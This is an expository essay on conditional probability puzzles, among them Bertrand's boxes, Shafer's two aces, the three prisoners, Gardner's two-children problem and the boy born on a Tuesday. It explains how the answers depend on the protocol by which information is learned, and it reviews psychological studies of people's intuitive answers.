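The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand used the argument by cases correctly in 1889, in a puzzle that anticipates both the prisoners and Monty Hall, as Bayesian Spectacles' *Literal and Liberal Translations of Bertrand’s Box Paradox* (2021) points out. Three identical boxes each have two drawers, with a medal in every drawer. One box holds two gold medals, another two silver, and the third one of each. The puzzle has the same structure as the three cards, with drawers in place of faces. A person who picks a box has a 1/3 chance of getting the mixed one. Whichever metal the person finds on opening a drawer, two boxes remain possible, so the chance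 of the mixed box seems to rise to 1/2. Bertrand asked how opening a drawer could be enough to raise the chance, and concluded that the reasoning must be wrong. The error is that the two remaining boxes, like the two remaining cards, are not equally likely.

*Bertrand's Boxes*, a worked lesson by Allen Downey, says Bertrand reached the right answer for the wrong reason, since opening a drawer can change the chance of the mixed box. In Downey's example, each box has three drawers, and the mixed box holds two gold medals and one silver. A gold medal then raises the chance of the mixed box from 1/3 to 2/5, but a silver medal lowers it to 1/4, and the weighted average is still 1/3. Bertrand was objecting to the conclusion that the chance rises whichever medal appears, which is impossible for any arrangement of drawers. His reason looks sound to me only on that reading, but that is what his text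 says.

### The two aces

The statistician Glenn Shafer used a card puzzle to make the same difficulty harder to dismiss. A dealer shuffles four cards, the ace and deuce of hearts and the ace and deuce of spades, and deals two to a colleague. One of the six equally likely hands contains both aces. The dealer asks, "Do you have an ace?" and the colleague says yes. This rules out the pair of deuces, so the chance of two aces is 1/5. If the dealer had asked, "Do you have the ace of hearts?" a yes would have left three possible hands, and the chance would have been 1/3.

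Anyone who has an ace has the ace of hearts or the ace of spades. The chance of two aces is 1/3 in either case, so it seems that it should have been 1/3 as soon as the colleague admitted to having an ace. The cases overlap here too. Three hands contain the ace of hearts and three contain the ace of spades, but only five contain an ace, because the pair of aces belongs to both groups. (The puzzle of the boy born on a Tuesday invites the same argument, with weekdays in place of suits.)

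Both 1/5 and 1/3 are correct, but for different questions. A colleague who holds only the ace of spades says yes to the general question and no to the one about hearts, so a yes to the question about hearts rules out more hands.

In Shafer's next version of the conversation, the dealer asks whether the colleague has an ace, and the colleague says yes and adds, with a smile, "in fact, I have the ace of hearts." Three hands remain possible, just as if the dealer had asked about hearts, but the chance of two aces now depends on why the colleague mentioned that card. Let h be the probability that a colleague with both aces names hearts. Two other hands contain the ace of hearts, and with either of them the colleague can name only that ace. The chance of two aces is therefore h/(2+h), provided that the colleague always names an ace. If a colleague with both aces picks one at random, h is 1/2 and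 the chance is 1/5, the same as before the dealer learned the suit. A reader works out this case in *drawing two aces*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong. The chance is 1/3 if the colleague always mentions hearts when possible, and 0 if the colleague always mentions spades when possible.

Another reader in *drawing two aces* insists that the answer to the general question is also 1/3, because one card is an ace and only one of the other three is. That would be right if somebody had turned up a particular card, as in a version that Neufeld and Finnestad describe, where the colleague draws one of the two cards and says whether it is an ace. There is then a definite "other card", just as there was a definite other die when one had rolled under the table.

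### Shafer's case for protocols

In *Comment*, Shafer (2021) repeats his 1985 conclusion that a person who learns B may replace P(A) with P(A|B) only if a protocol had already specified B as something they might learn.

His argument starts from Abraham de Moivre's eighteenth-century justification of the rule, which used bets. The probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second once the bettor regards the first as having happened. The second factor applies to a new situation in the game, in which the bettor knows that the first event has happened. If the game never reaches that situation, the betting argument doesn't apply. Prisoner A is never in the situation of knowing only that B will die, because he also knows that the guard, who had to avoid naming A, said "B".

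Shafer pictures a protocol as a branching tree, with a branch for each thing a person could learn at each step. Three yes-or-no answers in a row give eight possible histories, and so 2⁸ = 256 events. But the tree has only 15 points, counting the start and the eight ends, and only these correspond to something the person could know at some stage. We can write down conditional probabilities given the other 241 events, but nobody following this protocol would ever use them.

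Many Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and update them by conditioning, would reply that people should condition on everything they have learned, including the fact that they learned it. Sobel (1992), in *Kings and Prisoners (and Aces)*, similarly advises people to consider how they think they came to have the information. Shafer answers that this already requires a protocol, because the sample space must then list what the person would learn in every case. He considers it deceptive to leave that requirement unstated. Stating it makes clear that people often can't meet it, and he concludes that they also need other methods for evidence they did not anticipate.

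Loschi and colleagues argue that if A had not planned to ask anything and the guard simply told him that B would die, the appropriate sample space would have three outcomes and A's 1/2 would be correct. I think this goes too far, because even when the news is a surprise, A's chance depends on what else he might have heard. Pawitan has a version with no guard, in which the executions take place in random order and A hears on the news who died first. If it was B, the report is equally likely whether A or C is the one to go free, so A's chance is 1/2. But if someone had told A beforehand that he would not be the first to die, the same news would be certain if C goes free and have probability 1/2 if A does, so A's chance would be 1/3. A guard who volunteers a name, but would never tell a man to his face that he will die, resembles the second case. If A has no idea which case he is in, he has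 little reason to adopt either number.

### When the bare fact is enough

Protocols are often unknown, so it would help to know when a solver can safely ignore them. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2003) compares two sample spaces. The "naive" space lists only the states of the world, such as which prisoner goes free. The "sophisticated" space also lists what the observer hears in each state. For the prisoners, the naive space has three outcomes and the sophisticated one has four, because the guard can name either of the other two if A goes free.

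Conditioning on the bare fact gives the right answer exactly when the report is equally likely in every outcome compatible with it. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, equal likelihoods cancel, so the remaining outcomes keep the relative odds they had before. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random and use it when data are incomplete. For example, analysts can more safely ignore missing results in a study when a result's chance of going missing does not depend on its value.

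The guard's answers fail the test. The answer "B" is compatible with either A or C going free. The guard is certain to say "B" if C goes free, so he would also have to be certain to say it if A does, which means that q must be 1. But then he never says "C" when A goes free and always says it when B does, so the answer "C" fails the test. Whatever rule the guard follows, A can't be right after both answers by conditioning only on the fact that the named prisoner won't go free.

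Grünwald and Halpern prove that conditioning on the bare fact is safe for every choice of probabilities only if the possible reports never overlap. The dealer's direct questions meet this condition because each answer is either yes or no. The volunteered ace doesn't, because a colleague with both aces could name either one.

Overlapping reports can still satisfy the condition in special cases. Suppose the guard is willing to name any of the three men who will die, including A. He then has two names to choose from whoever goes free, and the condition holds for all three names only if he chooses between the two with equal probability. When this guard names B, A's chance of going free does rise to 1/2. But one time in three, he will tell A that A himself is going to die.

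Building the larger space is often impractical. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a puzzle by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen in which a soldier, Judy Benjamin, is lost in territory with a Red half and a Blue half, each divided into two company areas. At first, all four areas seem equally likely to her. Headquarters then tells her by radio that, if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3:1 that she is in the Headquarters Company area. One well-known updating rule, which changes the old probabilities as little as possible by a standard measure, makes it more likely than not that she is in Blue territory, although the message seems to give no information about which half she is in. To check this result against a protocol, she would need to know every message headquarters might have sent and in what circumstances, and she could hardly have listed these before making the call.

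### When the guard's answer does tell A something

A told the guard that the name could not affect his chances, because at least one of the others must die. Many people solve the puzzle by accepting this claim, which is true when the prisoners have equal chances and the guard's coin is fair. But A's reason does not prove it. Shimojo and Ichikawa showed this by changing the starting chances of being freed to 1/4 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/2 for C. The guard still tosses a coin when he could name either B or C, and he names B. The odds of A's freedom to C's are now 1/4 × 1/2 to 1/2 × 1, or 1:4, so A's chance has fallen from 1/4 to 1/5.

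When the guard says "B", one of A's two rivals is ruled out, yet A's chance of going free falls from 1/4 to 1/5. It falls because C was the most likely to go free from the start, and the guard has to say "B" if C goes free. If the guard had said "C", A's chance would have risen to 1/3. The two answers have probabilities 5/8 and 3/8, so the weighted average of A's new chances is 1/4, A's starting chance. In general, whatever A's starting chance, it falls if the guard names the rival who was less likely to go free and rises if he names the other one.

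Falk (1992), in *A closer look at the probabilities of the notorious three prisoners*, examined several simple rules for predicting how a prisoner's chance of going free will change and found that none holds in general. Falk (1990), in *Another Look at the Probabilities of the Notorious Three Prisoners*, sets out the test that does work. It compares the likelihood of the guard's report if A goes free with the weighted average of its likelihoods if B or C does. In the standard puzzle, the report has likelihood 0 if B goes free and 1 if C does, and the two cases have equal weight. The average is 1/2, which equals the likelihood if A goes free, so A's chance doesn't change. In the unequal version, C has twice B's weight, so the average is 2/3. The likelihood if A goes free is lower than that, so his chance falls. The test is the odds form of Bayes's rule, with the cases where B or C goes free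 combined into one hypothesis.

Shimojo and Ichikawa gave versions of the puzzle to 161 students at the University of Tokyo, few of whom had studied statistics, and asked for quick, intuitive answers. Nearly all the answers followed one of three rules, which the researchers call "subjective theorems".

| Rule | Equal chances | A 1/4, B 1/4, C 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases: the remaining men have equal chances | 1/2 | 1/2 |
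| Constant ratio: the remaining men keep their relative chances | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Irrelevant, therefore invariant: A's chance stays the same | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Bayes's rule, with a guard who tosses a coin | 1/3 | 1/5 |

About half of the students got the standard puzzle right, but mostly because they thought the guard's answer was irrelevant, as the unequal version shows. Of the 19 students who saw that version first in one experiment, about half said 1/3, the rest said 1/4, and nobody said 1/5. Both answers use the starting chances, so these students had not ignored them, which is a common explanation for errors of this kind. Removing A's argument from the story, in case it had suggested an answer, made little difference.

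The constant-ratio rule gives the same answers as the event reading. It would be correct if A had asked, "Will B die?" and the guard had said yes, because that reply is certain whether A or C goes free. The students who used the rule may therefore not have thought about how the guard chooses a name. To test this, the researchers gave 30 students two versions of the standard puzzle, each with a note about the guard. In one version he was equally likely to give either name when he had a choice, so the right answer was 1/3. In the other he always said "B" when he had a choice, so the right answer was 1/2. The answers did not differ significantly between the two versions, or from those of students who had received no note. Three students in one group of 15 did change their answers in the right direction, but their explanations showed that they had only switched to another of the rules.

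With 30 students, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but its result agrees with Mueser and Granberg's finding that fuller rules barely changed people's answers to the Monty Hall problem. The students had the relevant assumption in front of them and didn't use it. Falk and Konold (1992), in *The Psychology of Learning Probability*, write that a puzzle is often solved once the modelling assumptions are explicit, which may be true for someone who knows what to do with them. The five-minute limit wasn't the main obstacle either. In a pilot study, Shimojo and Ichikawa gave four graduate students with some training in statistics as long as they wanted, and none of them found the Bayesian answers. Even after the students could follow the correct reasoning, it still went against their intuition.

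## Two children, at least one of them a boy

Prisoner A knows that a guard answered his question, but in another puzzle from 1959, Martin Gardner stated a fact about a family without explaining how anyone had learned it. Mr. Jones has two children, and the older one is a girl. What is the probability that both are girls? Mr. Smith has two children, and at least one of them is a boy. What is the probability that both are boys?

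Assume that boys and girls are equally common and that one child's sex doesn't affect the other's. With the older child written first, the four kinds of family (BB, BG, GB and GG) are then equally likely. Mr. Jones's family is GG or GB, so the probability that both his children are girls is 1/2. Mr. Smith's family is BB, BG or GB, and Gardner gave 1/3 as the probability that both his children are boys.

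### Gardner's correction

Gardner later changed his mind about Mr. Smith. *Martin Gardner's Mistake* (Khovanova, 2011) quotes his correction, which says that the answer depends on how somebody found out that there was at least one boy. In his first procedure, somebody picks Mr. Smith from a list of all two-child families with at least one boy, and the answer is 1/3. In his second, somebody picks Mr. Smith from all two-child families, and he makes a true statement of the form "at least one is a boy" or "at least one is a girl", tossing a coin if he has one of each. The answer is then 1/2.

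A single formula covers both procedures. Suppose a father of two boys always says "at least one is a boy", and a father of a boy and a girl says it with probability r. Two-boy families make up 1/4 of the total and mixed families 1/2, so the odds in favor of two boys after the remark are 1/4 to r/2, or 1:2r. The probability of two boys is therefore

1 / (1 + 2r).

The probability that both children are boys depends on r, the probability that a father of a boy and a girl mentions the boy. If r is 1, every father with a son mentions a boy, and the answer is 1/3. If r is 1/2, the answer is 1/2. If r is 0, every father with a daughter mentions her, so a father who mentions a boy must have two, and the answer is 1.

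Khovanova also describes a boastful Mr. Smith who mentions as many sons as he can. He would say "I have two boys" if he had them, so when he says "at least one", the probability of two boys is 0. If s is the probability that a father of two boys says only that at least one is a boy, the formula becomes s/(s + 2r), which covers this case and can take any value from 0 to 1.

Scientific American's *Melt Your Mind with These Probabilities* reprints the puzzle with the answer 1/3 and leaves out the correction. It adds that if someone flips two coins and tells you that at least one is heads, you can bet that the other is tails and expect to win two times out of three. That is right if the person announces heads whenever there is one. In *The Irksome Tuesday Boy Problem*, the writer Rob Eastaway instead looks at one of the two coins at random and announces "at least one is a head" or "at least one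 is a tail", according to what he sees. The coins then match in about half the games.

Khovanova often met men who passionately defended 1/3. When she pressed them, she found they had assumed that a man with a son and a daughter wouldn't bother to talk about the daughter. Most people who answer 1/3 probably don't imagine a father speaking and instead use the event reading, which here gives the same number as r = 1.

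Even the undisputed answer to the Mr. Jones problem depends on a protocol. Readers assume that somebody checked the older child and would have reported a boy just as readily. Suppose instead that Mr. Jones likes to mention a daughter and say whether she is the older or the younger child, and that he picks one at random if he has two. If he has two girls, he says "the older is a girl" half the time. If he has an older girl and a younger boy, he always says it. Given that he says it, the probability of two girls is then 1/3.

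### "One" and "only one"

Gardner wrote "at least one", but people who retell the puzzle often drop "at least". Eastaway mentions that Richard Wiseman posed it on a BBC radio program as "he has two children, one of them is a boy". Many listeners were cross when the next episode gave the answer as 1/3.

Some people take "one of them is a boy" to mean that the other is not. A friend of Keith Ellis insisted that "one" literally means "only one", and Ellis sent their argument to the linguistics blog Language Log. Mark Liberman disagrees with the friend in his reply, *One = only one?*. Hearers often infer that a stronger statement is false because the speaker chose a weaker one, which linguists call a scalar implicature. For example, someone who says "some" when they could have said "all" seems to mean "not all".

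Liberman quotes John Stuart Mill, who explained the inference in 1865. If an acquaintance says "I saw some of your children to-day", you may conclude that he didn't see all of them. The words don't mean that, but he would probably have said so if he had seen them all. In the formula, this means that s is small. Suppose that fathers of two boys say "one is a boy" only one time in ten, and that r is 1/2. The probability of two boys is then 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or 1/11. Ellis's friend assumed that s = 0, which makes Mr. Smith the boastful father.

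This ambiguity can explain why people get annoyed with the puzzle, but it doesn't explain the usual answer. Someone who takes the puzzle to mean "only one" should say that two boys are impossible, yet most people say 1/2. Liberman also cites Ira Noveck and Anne Reboul, who surveyed experiments and report that children and adults readily find the plain meaning, "at least one", while the narrower meaning takes extra effort.

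### Meeting Mr. Smith in the street

In 1982 the psychologists Maya Bar-Hillel and Ruma Falk discussed another version of the Mr. Smith puzzle in *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities*. We know that Mr. Smith has two children, and we meet him walking with a boy whom he introduces as his son. What is the probability that the other child is a boy?

If Mr. Smith picks at random which child to bring, the probability that he has two boys is 1/2. Either child could come along from each of the four kinds of family, so the sample space has eight equally likely outcomes. His companion is a boy in four of them, two from BB and one each from BG and GB. Gardner's argument would give 1/3 here, because it treats the three kinds of family that remain after the meeting rules out two girls as equally likely. They are not, because a father who also has a daughter might have brought her instead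 of his son.

Bar-Hillel and Falk (1982) then imagine a culture in which a father with a son always takes a son on his walks. In that culture, BB, BG and GB are equally likely to produce the meeting, so 1/3 is correct.

Their central advice is to model both the outcome that the solver was given and the experiment that produced it. For the walk, this means including the choice of companion as well as the children's sexes. For Gardner's puzzle, it means including what Mr. Smith might have said. He presumably knows the sex of both his children, so he could choose which true statement to make about them.

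The mathematician Peter Winkler thinks a spontaneous remark will hardly ever justify 1/3. In his essay *Conditional Probability and "He Said, She Said"*, that answer requires somebody to ask the father, for reasons unconnected with his family, whether he has at least one son, and the father must be made to answer yes or no. In Eastaway's version, a stranger in a shopping mall asks "Is at least one of them a boy?" Eastaway challenged his readers to find a real situation in which the answer was 1/3. After three years he still had none, though one reader had offered an invented example about insurance and a boys' school.

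Winkler eventually supplied a real example. As Eastaway recounts in *The Two-Ewes-Day Problem*, a friend of Winkler's was expecting fraternal twins and had a positive result on a very reliable test that detects a Y chromosome if at least one twin is a boy. She hoped the other twin was a girl and thought the odds were no better than even, but they were 2:1 in her favor, because the test would have been positive for BB, BG and GB. Falk's chromosome test, which examined one twin picked at random, works like the meeting in the street. If that test finds a boy, the probability that fraternal twins are both boys is 1/2.

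### Is an ambiguous puzzle worth solving?

Nathan (1986), in *How Not to Solve It*, objected to this kind of analysis. Nathan wanted to separate formalizing a problem sharply from solving it, and held that formalizing a probability problem requires listing the cases in the sample space explicitly. On this view, puzzles like Mr. Smith's contain no paradox, because they are either ambiguous, and so have no solution, or quite straightforward.

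Bar-Hillel (1989), in *How To Solve Probability Teasers*, replied that this amounts to making sure in advance that a problem has a unique solution, and that Nathan says little about how to do it. Real-life problems don't come with that guarantee. Bar-Hillel thought solvers should learn to recognize common mistakes in turning such problems into mathematics.

Nathan is right about Gardner's wording, and his distinction between formalizing and solving is the same as the distinction between modelling and calculation. In a 1996 review of the unstated assumptions behind such puzzles, the psychologist Raymond Nickerson also found that Mr. Smith's answer depends on the exact wording and on what the solver assumes. But an unambiguous puzzle can still be hard to formalize. Bar-Hillel and Falk gave the three-card puzzle, which leaves out nothing important, to undergraduates taking a probability course,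 and 66% of them answered 1/2.

The expectant mother couldn't send her problem back for rewording either. She needed to know the value of r, that is, whether the test would have been positive for a boy and a girl. Finding that out is formalizing the problem, as Nathan wanted, but it requires knowing what to ask. The formula s/(s + 2r) is therefore a more useful response to Gardner's puzzle than a refusal to answer, because it identifies the two facts a solver has to find out.

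### Dividing, removing and counting

Very few people who answer 1/2 seem to get there by thinking about what Mr. Smith might have said. In *Partition–Edit–Count*, Craig Fox and Jonathan Levav propose that people use a simpler method: they divide the situation into cases that look interchangeable, remove those that the new information excludes, and count what is left. The wording of the question influences which cases people start with.

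Fox and Levav (2004) tested this on 122 business students who had recently studied conditional probability. In one version, Mr. Smith says that he has two children and that at least one is a boy, and the question is whether "the other child" is a boy. "The other child" suggests just two cases, boy and girl, neither of which can be ruled out. In the other version, he says "it is not the case that they are both girls", and the question is whether both are boys. This wording should make people think of all four possible families (boy-boy, boy-girl, girl-boy and girl-girl).

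| Answer | "At least one is a boy": is the other a boy? (60 students) | "Not both girls": are both boys? (62 students) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 85% | 39% |
| 1/3 | 3% | 31% |
| 1/4 | 3% | 24% |
| Other | 8% | 6% |

Students would get 1/4 if they listed the four families and forgot to remove GG. This answer was common only in the version that suggested four families.

In 47% of the intelligible explanations for the first version, students argued that news about one child reveals nothing about the other, and in another 40% they listed cases. In the second version, 84% listed cases. Just over half of these students used the four families, but 37% used three types: two boys, two girls, and one of each. Removing the two girls leaves two types, and counting them gives 1/2. As in the three-card puzzle, the mistake is to count the types as equally likely, when families with one of each are twice as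 common as families with two boys. The answer 1/2 can therefore come from at least two models, one about a single child and one about types of family.

The percentages are a poor measure of how many students went wrong. Fox and Levav treat 1/3 as the correct answer to both versions, but Mr. Smith is speaking in both, and the answer is 1/2 if he tosses a coin to choose between true remarks when he has a boy and a girl. Fox and Levav also changed his remark and the question at the same time, so we can't tell from the experiment which change mattered more. The students' explanations are more informative. Fox and Levav had categories for listing cases, calculating, saying that the news was irrelevant, and any other coherent strategy. An argument about Mr. Smith's choice of words would probably belong in the last category, which contained 4% of the intelligible explanations in the first version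 and none in the second.

They found the same pattern in a card game based on Monty Hall, in which the protocol was clear. The experimenter shuffled five cards, one of them an ace, dealt two to the participant and kept three. He announced whether he would show none, one or two of his cards, then looked at his hand and turned up that many cards that were not the ace. He always holds at least two such cards, so the probability that he holds the ace stays at 3/5. Participants instead removed each exposed card and counted the rest, and their median answers were 3/5 when he showed no cards, 1/2 when he showed one and 1/3 when he showed two.

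In a follow-up, the experimenter said "These two cards are not the ace" and either turned them over or only pointed to them. The information was the same, but 26% answered correctly when he pointed, compared with 8% when he turned the cards over. Different assumptions about his protocol can't easily explain this difference, since he followed the same one both times. It arose because face-up cards are easier to rule out.

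People don't rely on counting alone when they know something about the cases. Fox and Levav asked other students about two baseball games between the Dodgers and the weaker Mets, a question with the same structure as Mr. Smith's. Some were told to assume that the Dodgers would win at least one game, and others that they would not lose both. In the children's puzzle, 93% of answers were exactly 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, but in the baseball question only about a third of students given the "at least one" wording and a fifth of those given the "not lose both" wording answered with one of those numbers. The "not lose both" wording still produced lower estimates of the chance that the Dodgers would win twice.

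Mel Rutherford later criticized researchers who had used the children's puzzle, because small changes in its wording can change the correct answer. Bar-Hillel (2010), in *A Commentary on Mel Rutherford's 'On the Use and Misuse...'*, agreed about the wording but pointed out that in Rutherford's own data, people's intuitive answers differed systematically from the correct one even when the problem had only one correct answer. Ambiguity makes some answers of 1/2 defensible, but it is not why most people give that answer.

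### Vos Savant's survey

Marilyn vos Savant encountered the same intuition in 1996, when a reader of her column asked about a woman and a man who each have two children. The woman has at least one son, and the man's firstborn is a son. Vos Savant (1996) answered that the probability of having two boys is 1/3 for the woman and 1/2 for the man. Readers sent angry letters, as they had over Monty Hall, and one proposed closing any power plant approved by a nuclear engineer who had written in to agree with her.

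Eldon Moritz of Texas offered $1,000 to charity if vos Savant could prove him wrong. She accepted and asked women readers with exactly two children, at least one of them a boy, to write in with the sexes of both. Of the 17,946 replies, 35.9% came from women with two boys.

The replies came from volunteers, so the percentage could be off if mothers of two boys were more or less likely than other mothers to write. Stansfield and Carlton (2009), in *The Most Widely Publicized Gender Problem in Human Genetics*, compared it with interview data from a federal health survey. Among 33,365 two-child families with at least one boy, 34.0% had two boys. They also calculated the expected share, given that slightly more boys than girls are born. If there are k boys for every girl, the share of two-boy families among those with at least one boy is k/(k + 2), which is 34.4% for 105 boys per 100 girls.

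The survey therefore confirmed a fact about families, but its design had already fixed how they were selected. Vos Savant invited every mother of two children with at least one boy to reply, which is the first of Gardner's two procedures. Among 400 mothers of two children, about 100 would have two boys, 200 one of each and 100 two girls. Of the 300 who could reply, 100, or one third, would have two boys. If she had instead asked all 400 to report the sex of whichever child had the next birthday, the 100 mothers of two boys would all have reported a boy, and so would about 100 of the mothers with one of each. About half of the reported boys would then have had a brother. Both surveys would be accurate, but neither could show what somebody means by telling you that a woman has a son.

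The result did count against most of vos Savant's critics, because they weren't asking how anyone had learned about the boy. One wrote that each parent had "one additional child" whose sex had nothing to do with the other facts. This treats the woman's boy as a particular child, like the man's eldest. Moritz wrote only that the woman and the man had equal chances of two boys. Another reader, Gary Burke, sent vos Savant a "proof" that she was wrong. More than a year later he found his mistake and mailed her a $1,000 check for the American Heart Association, although he had never made a bet.

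## The boy born on a Tuesday

In March 2010 the puzzle designer Gary Foshee gave a very short talk in Atlanta, at a convention for admirers of Martin Gardner. He said that he had two children and that one was "a boy born on a Tuesday", and he asked for the probability that he had two boys. He added that people first wonder what Tuesday has to do with it, and that the answer is everything. People laughed and shook their heads, even in a room full of mathematicians, according to Science News' *When intuition and math probably look wrong*.

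The journalist Alex Bellos, who reported the talk, gave the answer as 13/27, or about 48%. Without the weekday, Foshee's question becomes Gardner's question about Mr. Smith, and the same method gives 1/3. A boy's day of birth has no effect on his sibling's sex, so it is hard to see why mentioning it should change the answer so much.

### Counting 196 families

The model keeps the assumptions from Mr. Smith's case and adds that a birth is equally likely to fall on any day of the week, independently of everything else. It leaves out twins, who usually share a birthday. Each child is one of 14 equally likely kinds, from Monday boy to Sunday girl, so a two-child family is one of 14 × 14 = 196 equally likely kinds.

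The possible two-child families fit on a square grid, with a row for each kind of older child and a column for each kind of younger child. A family has a Tuesday boy if it lies in the Tuesday-boy row or column. The row and column have 14 cells each and share one, the family with two Tuesday boys, so 14 + 14 − 1 = 27 cells qualify. Families with two boys occupy seven cells of the row and seven of the column, again sharing one, which makes 13. The other 14 have a Tuesday boy and a girl. On the event reading, the probability of two boys is therefore 13/27.

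The shared cell, the family with two Tuesday boys, should be counted only once. The grid already lists the older and younger child separately, so this family has a probability of 1/196, just as a double six has a probability of 1/36. In the comments on Andrew Gelman's blog post *Hype about conditional probability puzzles* (2010), several readers argued that it should count twice because either son could be the one Foshee meant, which gives 14 out of 28, or 1/2.

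The figure 14/28 is the answer to a different question, namely how likely it is that a Tuesday boy chosen at random has a brother. The 196 families contain 28 Tuesday boys, and 14 of them have a brother. Counting boys suits someone who happens to meet a Tuesday boy in the street, while someone with a list of all the families with a Tuesday boy would count families.

Gelman also got 13/27 at first, and then noticed that Foshee had said "one" rather than "at least one". If exactly one child is a boy born on a Tuesday, the case of two such boys is excluded and the answer is 12/26, or about 46%.

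### Why a rare trait moves the answer towards 1/2

Tuesday matters in this calculation only because one boy in seven has it as a birth day. Let p be the proportion of boys with some trait, and suppose that brothers have it independently of each other. If a family has one boy, the chance that it has a boy with the trait is p. If it has two, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)², which equals 2p − p². Two-boy families are half as common as families with one of each, so the odds in favor of two boys start at 1:2. The likelihood ratio is (2p − p²)/p, or 2 − p. The odds become (2 − p):2, and the probability of two boys is

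(2 − p) / (4 − p).

| What the boy is like | p | Probability of two boys |
|---|---|---|
| He has a birthday | 1 | 1/3 |
| He was born on a Tuesday | 1/7 | 13/27, about 0.481 |
| He was born on April 1 | 1/365 | 729/1459, about 0.4997 |
| He has a name that one boy in 1,000 has | 1/1000 | 1999/3999, about 0.4999 |

*Variations on the two-child problem* (Börgers and Nour Eddine, 2023) compares sons to raffle tickets. When few tickets win, a second ticket nearly doubles a family's chance of winning. This nearly offsets the fact that two-boy families are half as common as one-boy families, so the answer is close to 1/2. When every ticket wins, a second ticket adds nothing, and the answer is 1/3. In the Tuesday problem, a winning ticket is a son born on a Tuesday. The chance of winning is 13/49 with two boys, nearly double the 7/49 with one.

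*The Girl Born on Tuesday* (Downey, 2026) gives a more lopsided comparison, using girls instead of boys. One family has one girl and another has ten. Somebody picks one of the families at random and finds that it has a girl born on a Tuesday. The chance of this is about 14% for the small family and 79% for the large one, so the large family is more likely to be the one picked. Downey thinks the puzzle seems paradoxical because people confuse causes with evidence. Being born on a Tuesday doesn't make a girl's sibling a girl, but finding a girl born on a Tuesday is evidence about how many girls the family has.

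Ruma Falk discussed the same effect in a 2011 article, which Neufeld and Finnestad quote. A very narrow description fits at most one boy in almost any family, so Falk treats it as equivalent to seeing the boy in person. Once the description singles out one boy, we know which child is the other one, and the independence argument applies to that child as it did to the die on the floor. "Born on a Tuesday" does not always single out one boy, because both boys in a family may have been born on a Tuesday.

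Parents don't give two sons the same name, so learning a boy's first name seems to raise the probability of two boys all the way to 1/2. Whether it is exactly 1/2 depends on what parents do when the name they want is taken. Börgers and Nour Eddine get exactly 1/2 if there are n equally popular names and the second son gets one of the remaining n − 1. If instead each boy is named Adam with probability p unless an older brother already has that name, the answer is again (2 − p)/(4 − p). For p = 1/50, this is 0.4975, and a simulation of a billion families gave 0.49747.

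Paindaveine and Spindel (2022), in *Revisiting the name variant of the two-children problem*, assume that parents choose a second daughter's name from the names they haven't used, in proportion to popularity. Given that a family has a girl with a particular name, the probability that the other child is a boy can then lie anywhere between 0 and 2/3. For example, suppose a country has only two girls' names, and a first daughter is called Florida one time in ten and Mary otherwise. Every family with two girls has a Florida, because the second daughter gets the remaining name, but only one in ten families with a boy and a girl does. Among all two-child families, 1/4 have two girls and 1/20 have a boy and a girl called Florida, so a family with a Florida has two girls five times out of six. With hundreds of names, none of them very common, this model also gives about 1/2.

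### Four fathers who say the same thing

The count of 27 families describes a population, but Foshee's listeners heard only a remark. Khovanova works out what that remark implies under four protocols. In each, somebody picks a father of two at random, sends him home if he doesn't meet the requirement, and keeps picking until one does. That father then says, "I have a son born on a Tuesday."

The formula for Mr. Smith, s/(s + 2r), works here too. Now s is the probability that a randomly picked father of two boys makes this remark, and r is the same probability for a father of a boy and a girl.

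| The father's instructions | s | r | Probability of two boys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any father qualifies. He tosses a coin to choose a child, and gives that child's sex and day of birth. | 1/7 | 1/14 | 1/2 |
| He must have a son. He gives a son's day of birth, choosing at random if he has two sons. | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/3 |
| He must have a son born on a Tuesday, and he says so. | 13/49 | 1/7 | 13/27 |
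| He must have a child born on a Tuesday. He gives that child's sex, choosing at random if both were born on one. | 13/49 | 13/98 | 1/2 |

The answer 13/27 is correct only if the father was selected for having a son born on a Tuesday. If a coin toss decided which of his children he described, he could just as easily have mentioned a girl or another day, and Tuesday makes no difference. The probabilist Yuval Peres told Science News that the sex and birthday are then just information the father offers after being selected. Peres considers this the usual situation in real life, so the naive answer of 1/2 is usually the most reasonable.

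A rare detail does not always lead to 1/2. Börgers and Nour Eddine imagine a government that orders every family with at least one boy to send a boy to register for the draft. Mr. Smith, who has two children, arrives with a boy who introduces himself as Adam, a rare name, and the question is whether the child at home is also a boy. Suppose families with two boys toss a coin to decide which to send. They are about twice as likely as one-boy families to have an Adam, but send him only half the time. The two kinds of family are therefore about equally likely to send an Adam, and the probability of two boys is (2 − p)/(6 − p), just under 1/3, where p is the probability that a boy is named Adam. This is the same protocol as for the father who must have a son and gives the son's day of birth, with a name in place of the day.

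### Should the answer depend on the length of the week?

After many arguments with people who defended 13/27 as the answer to Foshee's own question, Khovanova invented an opponent called Jack. Jack agrees that the answer would be the same for any other day, and says it is still 13/27 if the father mumbles the day. If the father says that he has a son but can't remember what day the boy was born, that amounts to saying "I have a son." By Jack's reasoning the answer should still be 13/27, although he would give 1/3 for Mr. Smith.

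Khovanova then points out that Jack's method gives (2d − 1)/(4d − 1) for a week of d days. With a ten-day week the answer would be 19/39, so by this method the probability that the father has two sons depends on how many days the calendar puts in a week.

The mumbling argument resembles prisoner A's argument by cases, which fails when the cases overlap. Of the 196 kinds of family, 147 have at least one boy. Each weekday's list contains 27 of these, so the seven lists have 189 entries. The 42 extra entries come from families whose two boys were born on different days, and who appear on two lists. This is why 13/27 of the families on every list can have two boys while only 1/3 of all 147 do. However, a father who names one day is counted on only one list.

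Börgers and Nour Eddine blame ordinary language for part of the confusion. People say "if he has a boy named Adam, the probability of two boys is 1/2", which sounds as if having a boy named Adam determined something about that particular family. But 1/2 is only the proportion of families with a boy named Adam that have two boys.

The calendar objection works against Jack, who applies 13/27 to a father who would have named whichever day was true, but not against the calculation. If somebody asks a father, "Do you have a son born on a Tuesday?", the length of the week should matter, because in a longer week fewer boys would be born on Tuesdays and a yes would be slightly stronger evidence of two boys. Khovanova accepts 13/27 for this question, provided the father truthfully answers yes or no.

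She also wonders why nobody argues about the probability that the other child was born on a Tuesday too. The event reading gives a surprising answer here as well, 1/9, because both children were born on a Tuesday in only three of the 27 cells. If the father tossed a coin to decide which child to describe, the probability is 1/7.

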